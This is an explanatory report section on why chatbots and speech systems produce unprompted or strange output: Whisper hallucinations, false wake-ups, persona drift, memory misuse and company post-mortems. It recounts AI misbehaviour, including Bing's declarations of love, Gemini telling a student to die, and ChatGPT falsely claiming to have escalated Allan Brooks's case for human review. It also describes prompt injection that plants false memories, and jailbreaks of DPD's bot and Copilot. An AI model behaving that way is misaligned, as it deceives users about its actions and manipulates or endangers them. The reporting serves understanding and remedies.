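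Koenecke and colleagues checked the differences by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. This is probably an underestimate, because the method misses inventions that were identical in both runs. Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, false details about a person or an imitation of an authority. For example, after a sentence about a boy and an umbrella, Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. After "Cinderella danced with the prince and", it added "Thank you for watching!"

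Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Pauses may account for part of the gap, since on average 41% of a recording contained no detectable voice when the speaker had aphasia, compared with 15% for other speakers. In the researchers' statistical model, raising that share from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds of invented text by about 1.28 if the other characteristics in the model stay the same (e raised to the power 0.951 × 0.26, where 0.951 is the log-odds coefficient for the share without a voice).

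When the researchers retested the 187 recordings in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. They attributed the improvement to an update the previous month. A random sample of 250 recordings produced one new case, so the update does not seem to have moved the problem to other recordings.

#### Why silence is difficult

Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, explains that the part of Whisper that writes the transcript is a language model guided by sound. When the sound gives it little to go on, its knowledge of likely sentences takes over. A simplified formula shows the balance:

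P(text | sound) ∝ P(sound | text) × P(text)

The probability of a transcript given the sound is proportional to how well the sound fits the text, multiplied by how common the text is. Whisper does not calculate the two factors separately, but they help explain the result. Suppose a faint hum fits a blank transcript 20 times as well as it fits "Thank you for watching". If that sentence were 50 times as common in the training data as a blank transcript, it would still be 2.5 times as likely.

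Zolkepli tested Whisper on 1,810 clips that contained no speech, so the correct transcript was always blank. He also tested whether it could transcribe stock phrases when somebody did say them. The table compares one of OpenAI's versions with a related version that the Malaysian developer Mesolitica trained partly on audio without speech.

| Test | OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 | Mesolitica's version |
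|---|---|---|
| Wrote words over the background sound of a quiet room (42 clips) | 61.9% | 16.7% |
| Wrote words over music (600 clips) | 97.0% | 31.0% |
| Wrote words over other sounds (1,168 clips) | 89.9% | 9.3% |
| Transcribed stock phrases that somebody did say | 69.8% | 41.1% |

These rates are far higher than the 1.4% in *Careless Whisper* because that study used recordings of people talking. The rate for a voice assistant is probably in between, since a user talks for part of the time and pauses for the rest. Products can also use a separate detector to remove sections without a voice before Whisper processes them. Zolkepli measured the model itself, so his figures do not show how often users of a finished product would get invented text.

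The last row of the table shows that Mesolitica's simple repair made the model write less, but the model also left out more real speech. A filter can cause the same problem. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes a list of Whisper's most common invented phrases, which software can use to find and delete them. If the list includes "Thank you for watching", the filter might also delete the phrase when a speaker says it.

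Zolkepli therefore gave Whisper both kinds of example. He collected 40,891 phrases that it tends to invent, in 100 languages, and used synthetic speech to make recordings of them. He then trained 33 pairs of models, with the two models in each pair differing only in whether they received these recordings. In 31 pairs, the model that received them wrote fewer words over audio without a voice, and in 32 it transcribed more of the spoken phrases correctly.

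His best model wrote words over only one of the 42 quiet clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. But it still wrote words over 47.8% of the recordings in a harder set of real audio without voices, down from 99.9%. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a fix to the model that cut invented text over non-speech audio by more than 80% without making its transcripts of speech less accurate.

#### Whether the problem is limited to Whisper

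In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues took 187 recordings, chosen because Whisper had failed on them, and gave them to services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. They found no comparable invented text. However, this selection favoured Whisper's competitors, which might fail on different recordings.

Newer results show that Whisper is not the only speech recogniser that writes text over noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested four other speech recognition models on noise that should have produced no text. They wrote something for 25.2% to 35.5% of the files, compared with 4.5% for the paper's own system. The researchers assembled the noise set themselves, so these percentages are a poor guide to everyday use.

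Invented sentences matter more when nobody can check them. OpenAI added audio uploads to ChatGPT in October 2026 and warned that transcripts may contain errors. Users who upload a file can compare the transcript with the recording, but they can't do this with ChatGPT's meeting notes, introduced a week earlier, because the software deletes the audio once the notes are ready. If the notes contained an invented remark, the people at the meeting would have to rely on memory to dispute it.

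### Speakers that wake by mistake

A smart speaker has to detect its wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri", before it sends a request to the company's servers. It analyses sound from its microphone all the time, so even a very accurate detector will make mistakes.

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, measured these mistakes by playing 134 hours of television to seven speakers with assistants from Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. The 12 programmes contained about a million words of dialogue. A camera recorded when each speaker lit up, and the researchers monitored the speakers' network traffic. They used the subtitles to exclude cases in which a character had said the wake word. They played everything twice in the United States and twice in Britain, where they left out the Microsoft speaker because it was not on sale.

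Microsoft's assistant and an older Amazon speaker set to respond to "Echo" had the highest average rate, at 0.40 false activations an hour. Apple's speaker averaged 0.38. The highest rate for a single programme was 0.95 an hour, for Google's speaker during *The West Wing*. At 0.40 an hour, someone who watched four hours of television a day would get between one and two false activations a day. The programmes averaged 131 words a minute, so 0.40 an hour is about one false activation for every 20,000 words.

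Science Focus' *Alexa, how often do you listen in?* still gives a higher estimate of between 1.5 and 19 activations a day, from an early version of the same research. Dubois and colleagues later improved their analysis and replaced those findings.

Many false activations followed words that resembled the wake word. "I'm sorry" could activate Siri, "pickle" could activate a speaker whose wake word was "Echo", and "quartet" could activate Microsoft's Cortana. Unclear speech and foreign languages also increased false activations. *Narcos*, which has a lot of Spanish dialogue, produced 6.21 activations per 10,000 words across all the devices, more than any other programme.

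The false activations were hard to reproduce. When the researchers replayed the passages that had caused them, most passages activated a speaker again in less than a quarter of the attempts. Small differences in the sound that reached the microphone may explain this, or the companies may have adjusted their detectors during the study. Amazon's speakers did activate less often as the experiment went on.

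Dubois and colleagues found no evidence that the speakers recorded constantly, and most false activations were short. But on some devices, one in ten lasted at least eight to ten seconds, long enough to record part of a private conversation. Almost every activation sent audio to the company's servers. The study counted activations rather than spoken answers, so it does not show how often a speaker replied to the television. The devices are now old, and newer assistants such as Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home may have different rates.

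### Interruptions, copied voices and stray sounds

During a voice conversation, the software also has to detect when the user has finished speaking. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode used silence as the signal, and OpenAI acknowledges that it could treat a brief pause or background noise as the end of a turn. The assistant would then answer half a question or interrupt someone who was still thinking.

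In July 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Live, which processes incoming sound while it speaks. The model chooses many times a second whether to talk, listen, pause or interrupt. OpenAI reports that it waits when a user stops to think and copes better with background noise from traffic and nearby conversations. People who compared the two systems in conversations of five to ten minutes strongly preferred GPT-Live, including for how it handled turns and interruptions.

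OpenAI ran that comparison itself and did not report in its announcement how often either system spoke at the wrong time. A model that makes frequent choices also has many chances to make a mistake. At five choices a second, a ten-minute conversation would include 3,000, and an error rate of one in 1,000 would produce about three mistakes. GPT-Live also says "mhmm" and "yeah" while the user is talking. OpenAI intends these as signs of attention, but some users may take them for interruptions.

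#### The user's own voice

During tests of GPT-4o, the model behind Advanced Voice Mode, OpenAI found that in rare cases the assistant unintentionally imitated the user's voice when it answered. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) does not give a cause, but a likely one is that the same model processes and produces sound, so the user's voice is part of the input it continues. This would be similar to a text chatbot writing the user's side of a chat.

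OpenAI trained the model on replies in a few approved voices, then added a classifier that checks the voice while the assistant is speaking. If the voice does not match the approved one, the software ends the conversation. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful change of voice, and 96% of the English replies it flagged were in the wrong voice.

For other languages, precision was 0.95, and OpenAI warned that the classifier might disconnect more conversations than necessary. A user might therefore lose a conversation even though the voice sounded normal. The classifier does not stop the model from starting to imitate someone. OpenAI described unintended imitation as a remaining weakness of the model and relied on the classifier to limit its effects.

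#### Sounds like advertisements

The voice feature has also produced sounds that were not speech. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just got a major upgrade to its Advanced Voice Mode* quotes OpenAI's warning that an update might still produce "unintended sounds resembling ads, gibberish, or background music". Devicebase (2025) reproduces the release note containing the warning and dates it to 7 June 2025. One user reported that ChatGPT suddenly played an advertisement during a conversation. OpenAI did not serve advertisements at the time, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's voice is now more natural and can consistently translate conversations*.

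The company called these sounds rare hallucinations and said it was investigating them. If the training audio included broadcasts or online videos, the model could have learned that speech sometimes leads into music or a sponsor's message. This would resemble the thanks to viewers that Whisper sometimes adds to transcripts, but OpenAI has not confirmed this explanation. The company launched GPT-4o's voice feature with filters to block music, mainly because of copyright, so some sounds must have got past them, possibly because the filters did not recognise them as music.

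GPT-Live uses a fixed set of voices and has safeguards against imitating real people. OpenAI does not mention the stray sounds in its announcement, so it is unclear whether the new model still produces them.

### Messages the product is meant to send

Some unrequested messages come from a feature that is working as designed. In April 2024, for example, Meta AI answered in a Facebook group for parents. In late 2025, ChatGPT users saw app suggestions in unrelated conversations. Fixing the language model would not stop these messages, because the product's designers chose when to show them.

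Some unprompted messages are now a deliberate feature. After ChatGPT appeared to write first in 2024, TechRadar's *OpenAI says ChatGPT messaging first was a bug, not a new feature* suggested a useful version, which would remind people to book a restaurant it had recommended. In 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents in ChatGPT that keep working on a user's goals between conversations. On 28 October, it began a trial in which a dot can text Pro subscribers in the United States. The dot can write first, with "updates that may be relevant for you".

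A question about last week's symptoms would have been a fault in 2024, but it might now be an update from a dot. The user has to create the dot and turn on texting, so they have agreed to receive some kind of message, but not necessarily to each subject. The software decides what "may be relevant", and the dot uses the same memory for texts and in the app, so it could bring up something the user mentioned in another setting.

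Other changes in 2026 made ChatGPT write more often without a new message from the user. In August, OpenAI let some subscribers set up tasks that start when an email arrives or someone posts in a work channel. The user writes the instruction once, and other people's messages then trigger the replies. For some paying users, the company also added home page suggestions based on their past conversations and connected apps.

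Since October, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while it is still searching or reasoning, then add findings without another prompt. A user who thinks the first part is the whole answer may wonder why ChatGPT has started writing again. The added text is part of the answer to the original question, so it is not an unprompted reply.

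## Long conversations, stored memories and outside text

A reply that seems unrelated to the user's last message may relate to something else in the model's context, which is all the text the software supplies for that reply. The context may include an argument from an hour ago, a note the product saved last month or a web page the assistant has just read. The model processes all of this text together, without a separate step that picks out the latest question and discards the rest.

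The model's attention heads, which pass information along the text, use the softmax formula to give every earlier token a weight. Suppose a head gives the one token that matters a score of 8 and every other token 0. With 1,000 other tokens in the context, that token gets 75% of the weight. With 10,000 it gets 23%, and with 100,000 only 3%. Real models have many heads and train on long texts, so they usually do better than this, but added text still competes with the user's question for weight.

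### Bing's declarations of love

In February 2023, Microsoft was testing a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology in its search engine, Bing. Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, talked to it for two hours and described the conversation in an article that the NZ Herald reprinted. He asked the chatbot about the "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide, and pressed it to describe its own dark desires. It wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free.

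After about an hour, the chatbot said its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. Roose replied that he was happily married, and it told him he wasn't. He tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave him sensible advice and some links, then went back to declaring its love.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported problems in sessions of 15 or more questions. The company suspected that very long sessions could "confuse the model on what questions it is answering" and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the length and range of Roose's conversation with the chatbot might have contributed, but that he didn't know why it had declared its love.

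The second cause explains the chatbot's talk of dark desires fairly well, since Roose had asked for it, but explains its declarations of love less well, since he hadn't asked for them and tried to stop them. Once the first declaration was in the context, though, it made another more likely.

Microsoft soon limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, according to its *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. A turn was one question and one reply, and the software cleared the context after each session. Microsoft said most people found their answers within five turns.

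### Losing track of the task

Later experiments support the idea that long conversations make models less accurate, though they measure several different problems. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compares 15 models on requests given in full in one message and requests that a simulated user revealed over several messages. On average, the models performed 39% worse in the longer conversations. They often guessed at missing details, attempted a full answer too soon and then relied on it even when later messages conflicted with it.

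Most of the loss was in reliability. A model's best attempts at a task got only somewhat worse, but the gap between its best and worst attempts at the same task widened a lot. A user could therefore have one good long conversation and one bad one about the same thing.

The experiment tested incomplete instructions more than conversation length. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models had misunderstood what the user wanted, not lost any ability. Performance recovered significantly when they added a program that rewrote the user's messages as explicit instructions.

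Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense* describes research on "context rot", the decline in a model's ability to use information as the context grows. A 2023 Stanford paper found that models were poor at recalling facts from the middle of a conversation. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that even the most advanced models missed a subtly dangerous action up to 30 times more often when it came near the end of a long interaction.

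These results explain forgotten instructions and answers to old questions better than they explain a declaration of love, because a model that has lost track of the task may still give its wrong answer in its usual polite manner.

### Drifting out of character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured changes in manner directly. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and told each one to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. For each character, the model answered 240 questions under five different system prompts. The researchers averaged the model's hidden states for each character it played well enough, and did the same for replies in its ordinary manner. They then calculated a direction:

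v = a − r

Here a is the average for the ordinary assistant, r is the average across the characters, and the researchers call v the Assistant Axis. To find a reply's position on the axis, they multiplied its hidden-state numbers by the matching numbers in v and added the results. A high total means the model is close to its usual manner.

Three other AI models then simulated users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed within their usual range when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well outside it when the simulated user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. This happened with all three tested models and all three simulated users.

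The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply was from the previous one. Length alone therefore seems to matter less than what people say in long conversations, which fits Microsoft's second explanation better than its first. Length and content are hard to separate completely, because what someone writes at turn 12 depends on the first 11 turns.

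Some of the replies resembled Bing's. Qwen promised a lonely simulated user "I will be with you forever", and Llama told another that it had never interacted with anyone like them. In a separate conversation, Qwen moved back towards its usual manner after ordinary requests for explanations, much as Bing briefly did after the question about a rake.

A chatbot that leaves its usual manner does not necessarily become harmful. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a character in one message and sent it a harmful request in the next. The further the first reply was from the assistant's end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

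The study involved no real users and did not test the most advanced models. The models had no system prompt in the simulated conversations, whereas consumer products normally have one that describes how the assistant should behave.

### Gemini's hostile reply

In November 2024, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan was using Google's Gemini for homework about the challenges facing older adults. Gemini replied with a message to "you, human" that called him a burden on society and ended by asking him to die. CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* reports that the student and his sister, who was sitting next to him, were badly frightened. Gemini sent the reply after he asked it to verify a fact, according to Inquirer's *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* (2024).

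Google said the reply was "non-sensical" and violated its policies, and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones. In its statement, the company did not give a cause, describe the action, explain why Gemini's safety filters had let the message through or mention the length of the conversation.

The message was grammatical and kept to one theme, so "non-sensical" describes it poorly. It was unlike the incoherent text ChatGPT produced earlier that year, and a fault in the arithmetic is a less likely cause. The subject may have contributed. Writing about old age often discusses whether people feel unneeded or a burden, so the context may have made some of those words more likely. This wouldn't explain why Gemini directed them at the student, and nobody outside Google can test the explanation.

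### What the product remembers

A new conversation starts without the earlier turns, but it may include stored memories. Most assistants with this feature store short notes about the user and add them to the system context of later conversations, as Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *PersistBench*. ChatGPT can save a note after any message, while Claude saves notes at the end of a session. Some systems also search past chats and add the passages most similar to the new question.

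A stored note that a user is vegetarian helps when they ask for a recipe. But if the software adds every note to every conversation, the chatbot can also mention the user's diet when answering a question about a tax form, much as it can bring up an irrelevant line in a system prompt.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 cases, each pairing a set of notes with a question the notes shouldn't have affected. Each model answered each question three times and failed a case if the notes clearly and inappropriately influenced any of its answers. The median failure rate was 53%. GPT-5.2 failed in 4% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 18%, Gemini 3 Pro in 59.5% and Grok 4 in 86%.

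These rates are much higher than a user should expect, because the researchers used a search program to find combinations that would cause failures and counted a failure if any of three answers was bad. If the three answers were independent, a model that failed 53% of the time this way would get about 22% of single answers wrong (1 − 0.78³ ≈ 0.53). When the researchers randomly swapped the notes between questions, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. The models mostly went wrong when a note had a superficial link to the question, such as a shared phrase.

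*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) includes 318 easier questions, on subjects outside the user's stored interests. It scores answers from 0 to 100, where 100 means no unnecessary personal details. GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 without memory and between 38 and 78 with four different memory systems. The simplest system scored highest, and those that built summaries or a profile of the user scored lower.

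Hu and colleagues also found out why. The memory systems returned stored material even when none of it was relevant, and the models then gave each memory token more than twice as much attention as each token of the question.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, separated memory into a profile of the user, with details such as age, job and health, and a set of past chats. The table gives scores for five of their 13 models, again with 100 as the best. For the last column, the researchers told the model to consider, before answering, whether it needed the personal information.

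| Model | Profile only | Past chats only | Both | Both, with the extra check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97.3 | 100 | 96.5 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8 | 100 | 79.1 | 85.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 47.6 | 99.7 | 51.7 | 96.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 99.6 | 15.6 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.7 | 98.6 | 21.5 | 81.0 |

Past chats did almost no harm here, which seems to contradict *OP-Bench*. This is probably because Wang and colleagues used software that first checked whether a question needed any past chats, while the systems in *OP-Bench* tended to return something regardless. The profile had no such check. The researchers also attached it to the user's question, so a model could reasonably have treated it as something the user had just mentioned. Products that put notes in the system prompt may get better results.

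All three tests used invented or adapted conversations. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) provides some evidence from a real product, analysing 100 bad replies from a commercial assistant. Because the sample contains only failures, it shows that the problem occurs in practice, but not how often.

### Instructions from someone else

Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, can also make a reply look off-topic. An assistant that follows those instructions may drop the user's task, recommend a product or include a message the user never asked for.

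The effect normally ends with the conversation, because the page is no longer in the context. It can last much longer if the assistant saves something from the page as a memory. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) cites research in which hidden instructions caused assistants in public use to store false memories. It also cites a case affecting ordinary web users, in which "summarise with AI" links carried instructions for the assistant's memory. Someone who clicks such a link expecting a summary may also get a stored note. If the note favours a particular company, it could influence a recommendation weeks later, when the user has forgotten the page.

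To fix this, the provider has to stop outside text from creating notes without the user's agreement, and someone has to delete the notes already planted. Finding those notes is difficult because they may look harmless. In the experiments in *Remembered as Brief*, a stored style preference was enough to make models leave safety information out of later answers. A filter that looks for hostile or suspicious wording would probably miss such a note.

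### What the remedies cost

A session limit works even if nobody knows why long conversations go wrong, so it was a sensible emergency measure for Bing, but it also ends harmless conversations. Users soon asked for longer chats, and Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day. It also added a counter so that people could see when a session was about to end. Microsoft eventually allowed 30 turns per session and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

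In a study cited by Straight Arrow, chatbots failed 88% of the time after about nine turns of conversation with people who showed symptoms consistent with mental illness. Failures included promises such as "I'll always be here".

Users can get most of the benefit of a limit on conversation length by starting a new chat when a conversation goes wrong. They have to repeat any information that is still relevant, but restating it in one message may also help, since models do better with a complete request than with one spread over several messages. A new chat doesn't delete stored notes, so an odd remark that reappears there may come from memory.

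Some providers avoid the restart through compaction, in which software summarises the older parts of a conversation to make room. Jordan Gąsior-Kavishe of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, told Straight Arrow that odd behaviour could end up in the summary. If so, it would still influence the model after the original exchange was removed.

Switching memory off keeps all stored notes, including planted ones, out of replies, but the user also loses the useful notes. Filtering involves the same trade-off. Pulipaka and colleagues tried including only notes whose similarity to the question passed a threshold. The strictest setting cut inappropriate use from 50% to zero, but the models failed to use helpful notes 97% of the time, up from 20%. Having a second model choose the notes gave a much better trade-off, with inappropriate use falling to 31% and failures to use helpful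 notes rising from 19% to 27%.

For many questions, users may lose little by switching memory off. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator that had no information about the user chose the reply written without a profile in 62.5% of comparisons. An evaluator that had seen the profile still chose that reply in 54.8%. Personal information helped most when the right answer depended on the user and the conversation hadn't yet revealed enough about them. Someone who mainly asks factual questions would therefore lose less without memory than someone who wants weekly diet advice.

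The extra check in Wang and colleagues' experiment removes most of the irrelevant details while keeping memory on. The model has to write more before each answer, which takes more time and computing, and the check was much less effective against flattery that came from the user's profile.

Providers can also act on drift directly. Lu and colleagues tested a method called activation capping, which changes the model's hidden states whenever they move too far from the assistant's end of the axis:

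h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of hidden-state numbers, v is the axis scaled to a length of 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and a reply's position is 3, the formula adds 2 in the direction of v to bring it up to 5. If the position is 6, the formula leaves h unchanged.

The researchers applied this in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. It cut harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence. When they replayed the conversation in which Qwen had promised to stay forever, the capped model still offered support but encouraged the user to talk to other people.

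Many of the jailbreaks still worked with capping, because they had succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time without it. The tests of ability also left out creative writing, where users may want the model to leave its usual manner, so a novelist might find a capped assistant duller. Capping requires changing the model's hidden states, which users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini cannot do. Lu and colleagues suggest developers might instead train models to keep to their usual character, but they did not test this.

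## Finding the cause of a strange reply

A stored note, a hidden instruction, a trained habit and a numerical error in running the model can all produce the same odd remark, so a screenshot doesn't reveal the cause. It leaves out the system prompt, the memory and any custom instructions, which are standing requests that a user saves in the settings. Whoever took it may also have cropped out earlier turns, so a reply that someone spent an hour trying to get can look spontaneous.

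Provoked replies may also be common among screenshots even if few people provoke them. Suppose 1% of a million conversations are attempts to provoke an alarming reply, and one attempt in ten succeeds, while ordinary conversations go wrong once in 100,000. That gives 1,000 provoked replies and about ten spontaneous ones. Someone who assumed that every screenshot was provoked would be right 99% of the time but would miss a real fault behind the spontaneous replies.

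### When "the user provoked it" is a fair explanation

In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, tried and failed to track a parcel through the delivery firm DPD's chatbot. He asked it for a joke and then began to experiment. Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer* reports that the bot followed his instructions to swear at him and criticise the company. Fortune (2024) quotes the bot's reply that it would be helpful "even if it means swearing". In his post on X, Beauchamp mentioned that he had asked for a poem about DPD's failings, but he wrote only "It also swore at me" about the swearing. Anyone who read that sentence alone would have thought the bot had sworn unprompted.

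The poem was also partly the bot's doing. IBTimes UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears* reports that he asked for a poem about a chatbot that couldn't do anything, without naming DPD, and the bot wrote it about itself. The context probably explains this, since the bot's instructions presumably named the company and the earlier turns contained a failed search for a parcel.

DPD blamed an error after a system update the previous day and switched off the AI part of the service. The bot swore at that moment because Beauchamp asked it to, but it may have complied because of the update. To check whether the update mattered, someone would have to send the same requests to the version from before it. DPD published no such test and did not describe the update.

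Microsoft put more of the blame on users. In February 2024, people posted replies in which its chatbot Copilot called itself SupremacyAGI and claimed power over humans, and others posted disturbing replies about suicide. Microsoft said the behaviour was limited to a few prompts "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems", according to Fortune (2024). This is closer to jailbreaking than to prompt injection, the term Fortune used, because the users wrote the prompts themselves.

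Colin Fraser, a data scientist, asked Copilot whether he should end his life and received a reply that partly encouraged it. He told Fortune there was nothing "particularly sneaky or tricky" about what he had written. BTW Media reported that he was deliberately testing Copilot's limits and trying to get text that Microsoft would not want. Both accounts can be true, since a person can test a chatbot with a plain question.

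Blaming the user is fair when the user asked for the content and people with ordinary purposes would be unlikely to write the same thing. If someone tells a general chatbot to swear and it does, the request fully explains the reply. The request explains less about DPD's bot, since a company would want its customer service to stay polite whoever is asking. Fraser's question is a poor explanation for Copilot's reply, if the question was as plain as he says, because someone in real danger might type the same words and Copilot could not know whether the user was in danger or running a test.

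Microsoft also said that people would not see such replies when using the service "as intended". It gave no figures for how often ordinary conversations went wrong, so nobody outside the company could check the claim. In July 2025, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". His explanation has a similar weakness, because how readily a chatbot complies depends on how the company built it.

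### Why asking the chatbot is unreliable

Many people ask the chatbot itself what went wrong. In February 2023, when Microsoft declined to comment further on Bing's behaviour, the Associated Press reported that Bing "agreed to comment" (quoted by Willison). The chatbot wrote that it was unfair to portray it as insulting. In *Google AI turns on its maker in a brutally candid interview*, Thompson (2026) questioned Google's AI about its failings and presented it as knowing why it is "not very good".

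A chatbot explains its own behavior the same way it writes any other reply, by continuing the text. If a user asks why it performs so badly, a frank confession is a likely continuation whether or not the details are right. The chatbot's system prompt and any stored notes are in its context, and it can sometimes repeat them accurately. But it normally has no record of its training, the servers that handled the request or the company's decisions.

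Even a correct explanation from a chatbot may be useless if the user can't tell it from a wrong one. In May 2025, Grok gave conflicting accounts of its instructions on South Africa. One, that its creators had told it to address the subject, was fairly close to what xAI later said. Until then, users had no good reason to believe it over the others.

The consequences were more serious for Allan Brooks. For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged his belief that he had made discoveries on which the fate of the world depended. When he realised this was false, he wrote that someone needed to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation and that OpenAI would review it. Brooks doubted this and asked again. ChatGPT then claimed that his distress had set off an automatic alert and that it had raised another manually. A few hours later, it described the chat as a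 "high-severity incident" awaiting human review.

ChatGPT had made all of this up. With Brooks's permission, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words from the episode in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. He explains that ChatGPT cannot request a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation, and OpenAI confirmed this to him by email.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team himself. After an automated exchange, the team told him how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. When he complained that this missed the point, he got a general message about hallucinations. Adler recommends giving chatbots a current list of their own features and testing whether they describe those features honestly. This could have prevented the false promises, though it would not help a chatbot explain why it had written a particular reply.

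In October 2026, Jason Koebler of the news site 404 Media complained that ChatGPT was increasingly telling people with ordinary technical problems that they had found something newsworthy and that 404 Media could help. Willison reproduces the complaint.

Experiments confirm that chatbots' descriptions of themselves are easy to change. Myle's *Scientists Put ChatGPT, Grok, and Gemini Through 4 Weeks of Therapy* describes a study of 525 sessions in which researchers treated the chatbots as therapy patients and then gave them psychological questionnaires. Grok and Gemini described their training as a chaotic childhood with strict parents. The models were more likely to report symptoms when the questions came one at a time. When ChatGPT and Grok received a whole questionnaire at once, they sometimes seemed to recognise it and gave healthier answers. The study has not been peer-reviewed.

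In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked three small models, two from Google and one from Meta, how far each had a mind of its own. They then altered the models and asked the same questions again. The average answer was 2.17 on a scale from 0 to 10 before any changes. Altering the models' hidden states to weaken the effect of safety training raised the average to 4.77, while scores on a general knowledge test stayed the same. A different alteration, which strengthened a pattern linked to claims of consciousness, raised it to 7.04.

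Neither study measures whether the self-descriptions were accurate, and Kim and colleagues take no position on whether a model could be conscious. Measuring accuracy requires knowing the correct answer. OpenAI provided it in two cases: the Brooks case and a 2024 case in which ChatGPT claimed to have messaged a user first but had actually answered a blank message. ChatGPT was wrong both times, but two well-known failures don't show how often it is wrong in general.

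### How the companies' explanations compare

A company can examine its own logs and rerun old versions, so its explanation is usually the best evidence available, though the company also has a reputation to protect. The table compares seven explanations. The delay runs from the start of the fault or, for the goblins, from when OpenAI's staff first measured them.

| Case | Delay | Stated cause | Evidence shown | Repair | Could outsiders check the cause? |
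|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: nonsense from ChatGPT, February 2024 | One day | Bug in the arithmetic on some GPUs | None | Fixed within about eight hours | No |
| xAI: Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | Under two days | Unauthorised change to the prompt | None, not even the wording | Promised reviews, monitoring and published prompts | No |
| xAI: Grok's praise for Hitler, July 2025 | Four days | Update that brought back old instructions | Quoted lines, but no test results | Disabled the bot | No |
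| Anthropic: poor replies from Claude, August 2025 | Five weeks to the first status entry | Three separate faults in routing and computation | Dates, affected models and some rates | Fixed the faults and promised better tests | Only whether the symptoms fitted |
| Woolworths: Olive's "mother", February 2026 | Unclear | Lines that staff wrote years earlier | None | Removed the script | No |
| OpenAI: goblins in ChatGPT, 2025–26 | Five to six months | Reward for a "Nerdy" personality | Word counts and comparisons of rewards | Removed the reward, filtered training data and added a line to Codex's prompt | No, though the added line was public |
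| Anthropic: Claude's advice to sleep, 2026 | Several months | None beyond a "character tic" | None | Hoped to fix it in future models | No |

The quickest explanations came with the least evidence, but a long delay doesn't necessarily mean evasion. When a fault appears overnight, engineers can start with whatever changed the day before. A trained habit such as the goblins can take longer to explain because there is no recent change to check first.

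A useful post-mortem gives a cause specific enough that evidence could rule it out. Anthropic's account of its three faults gives the dates, models and kinds of chip involved, so a customer whose replies got worse in July 2025 could tell that these faults were not the cause. DPD's explanation, an "error" after an update, would fit almost any misbehaviour that week.

A post-mortem should also explain why the company's tests missed the fault and state what remains uncertain. Anthropic did both, and OpenAI's account of the goblins comes close. In its July account, xAI named a method and quoted the lines it blamed but left out the test results, so readers could not check how much each line mattered.

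Published material can help outsiders identify a chatbot's habit before the company explains it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* includes a post of 28 April 2026 by Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania. He had seen the instruction about goblins in Codex's prompt and assumed that the model would otherwise "mention goblins a lot". He was right about the habit, but the prompt didn't show what caused it.

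No law appears to require a company to publish an explanation of what caused an odd reply. The EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, require some developers to report serious incidents. But those reports go to the authorities, and the rules mainly cover grave harm, such as deaths. Developers would not normally have to report a reply that contains swearing or mentions goblins.

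### What a user can check

A user has no access to logs but can rule out several causes in a few minutes.

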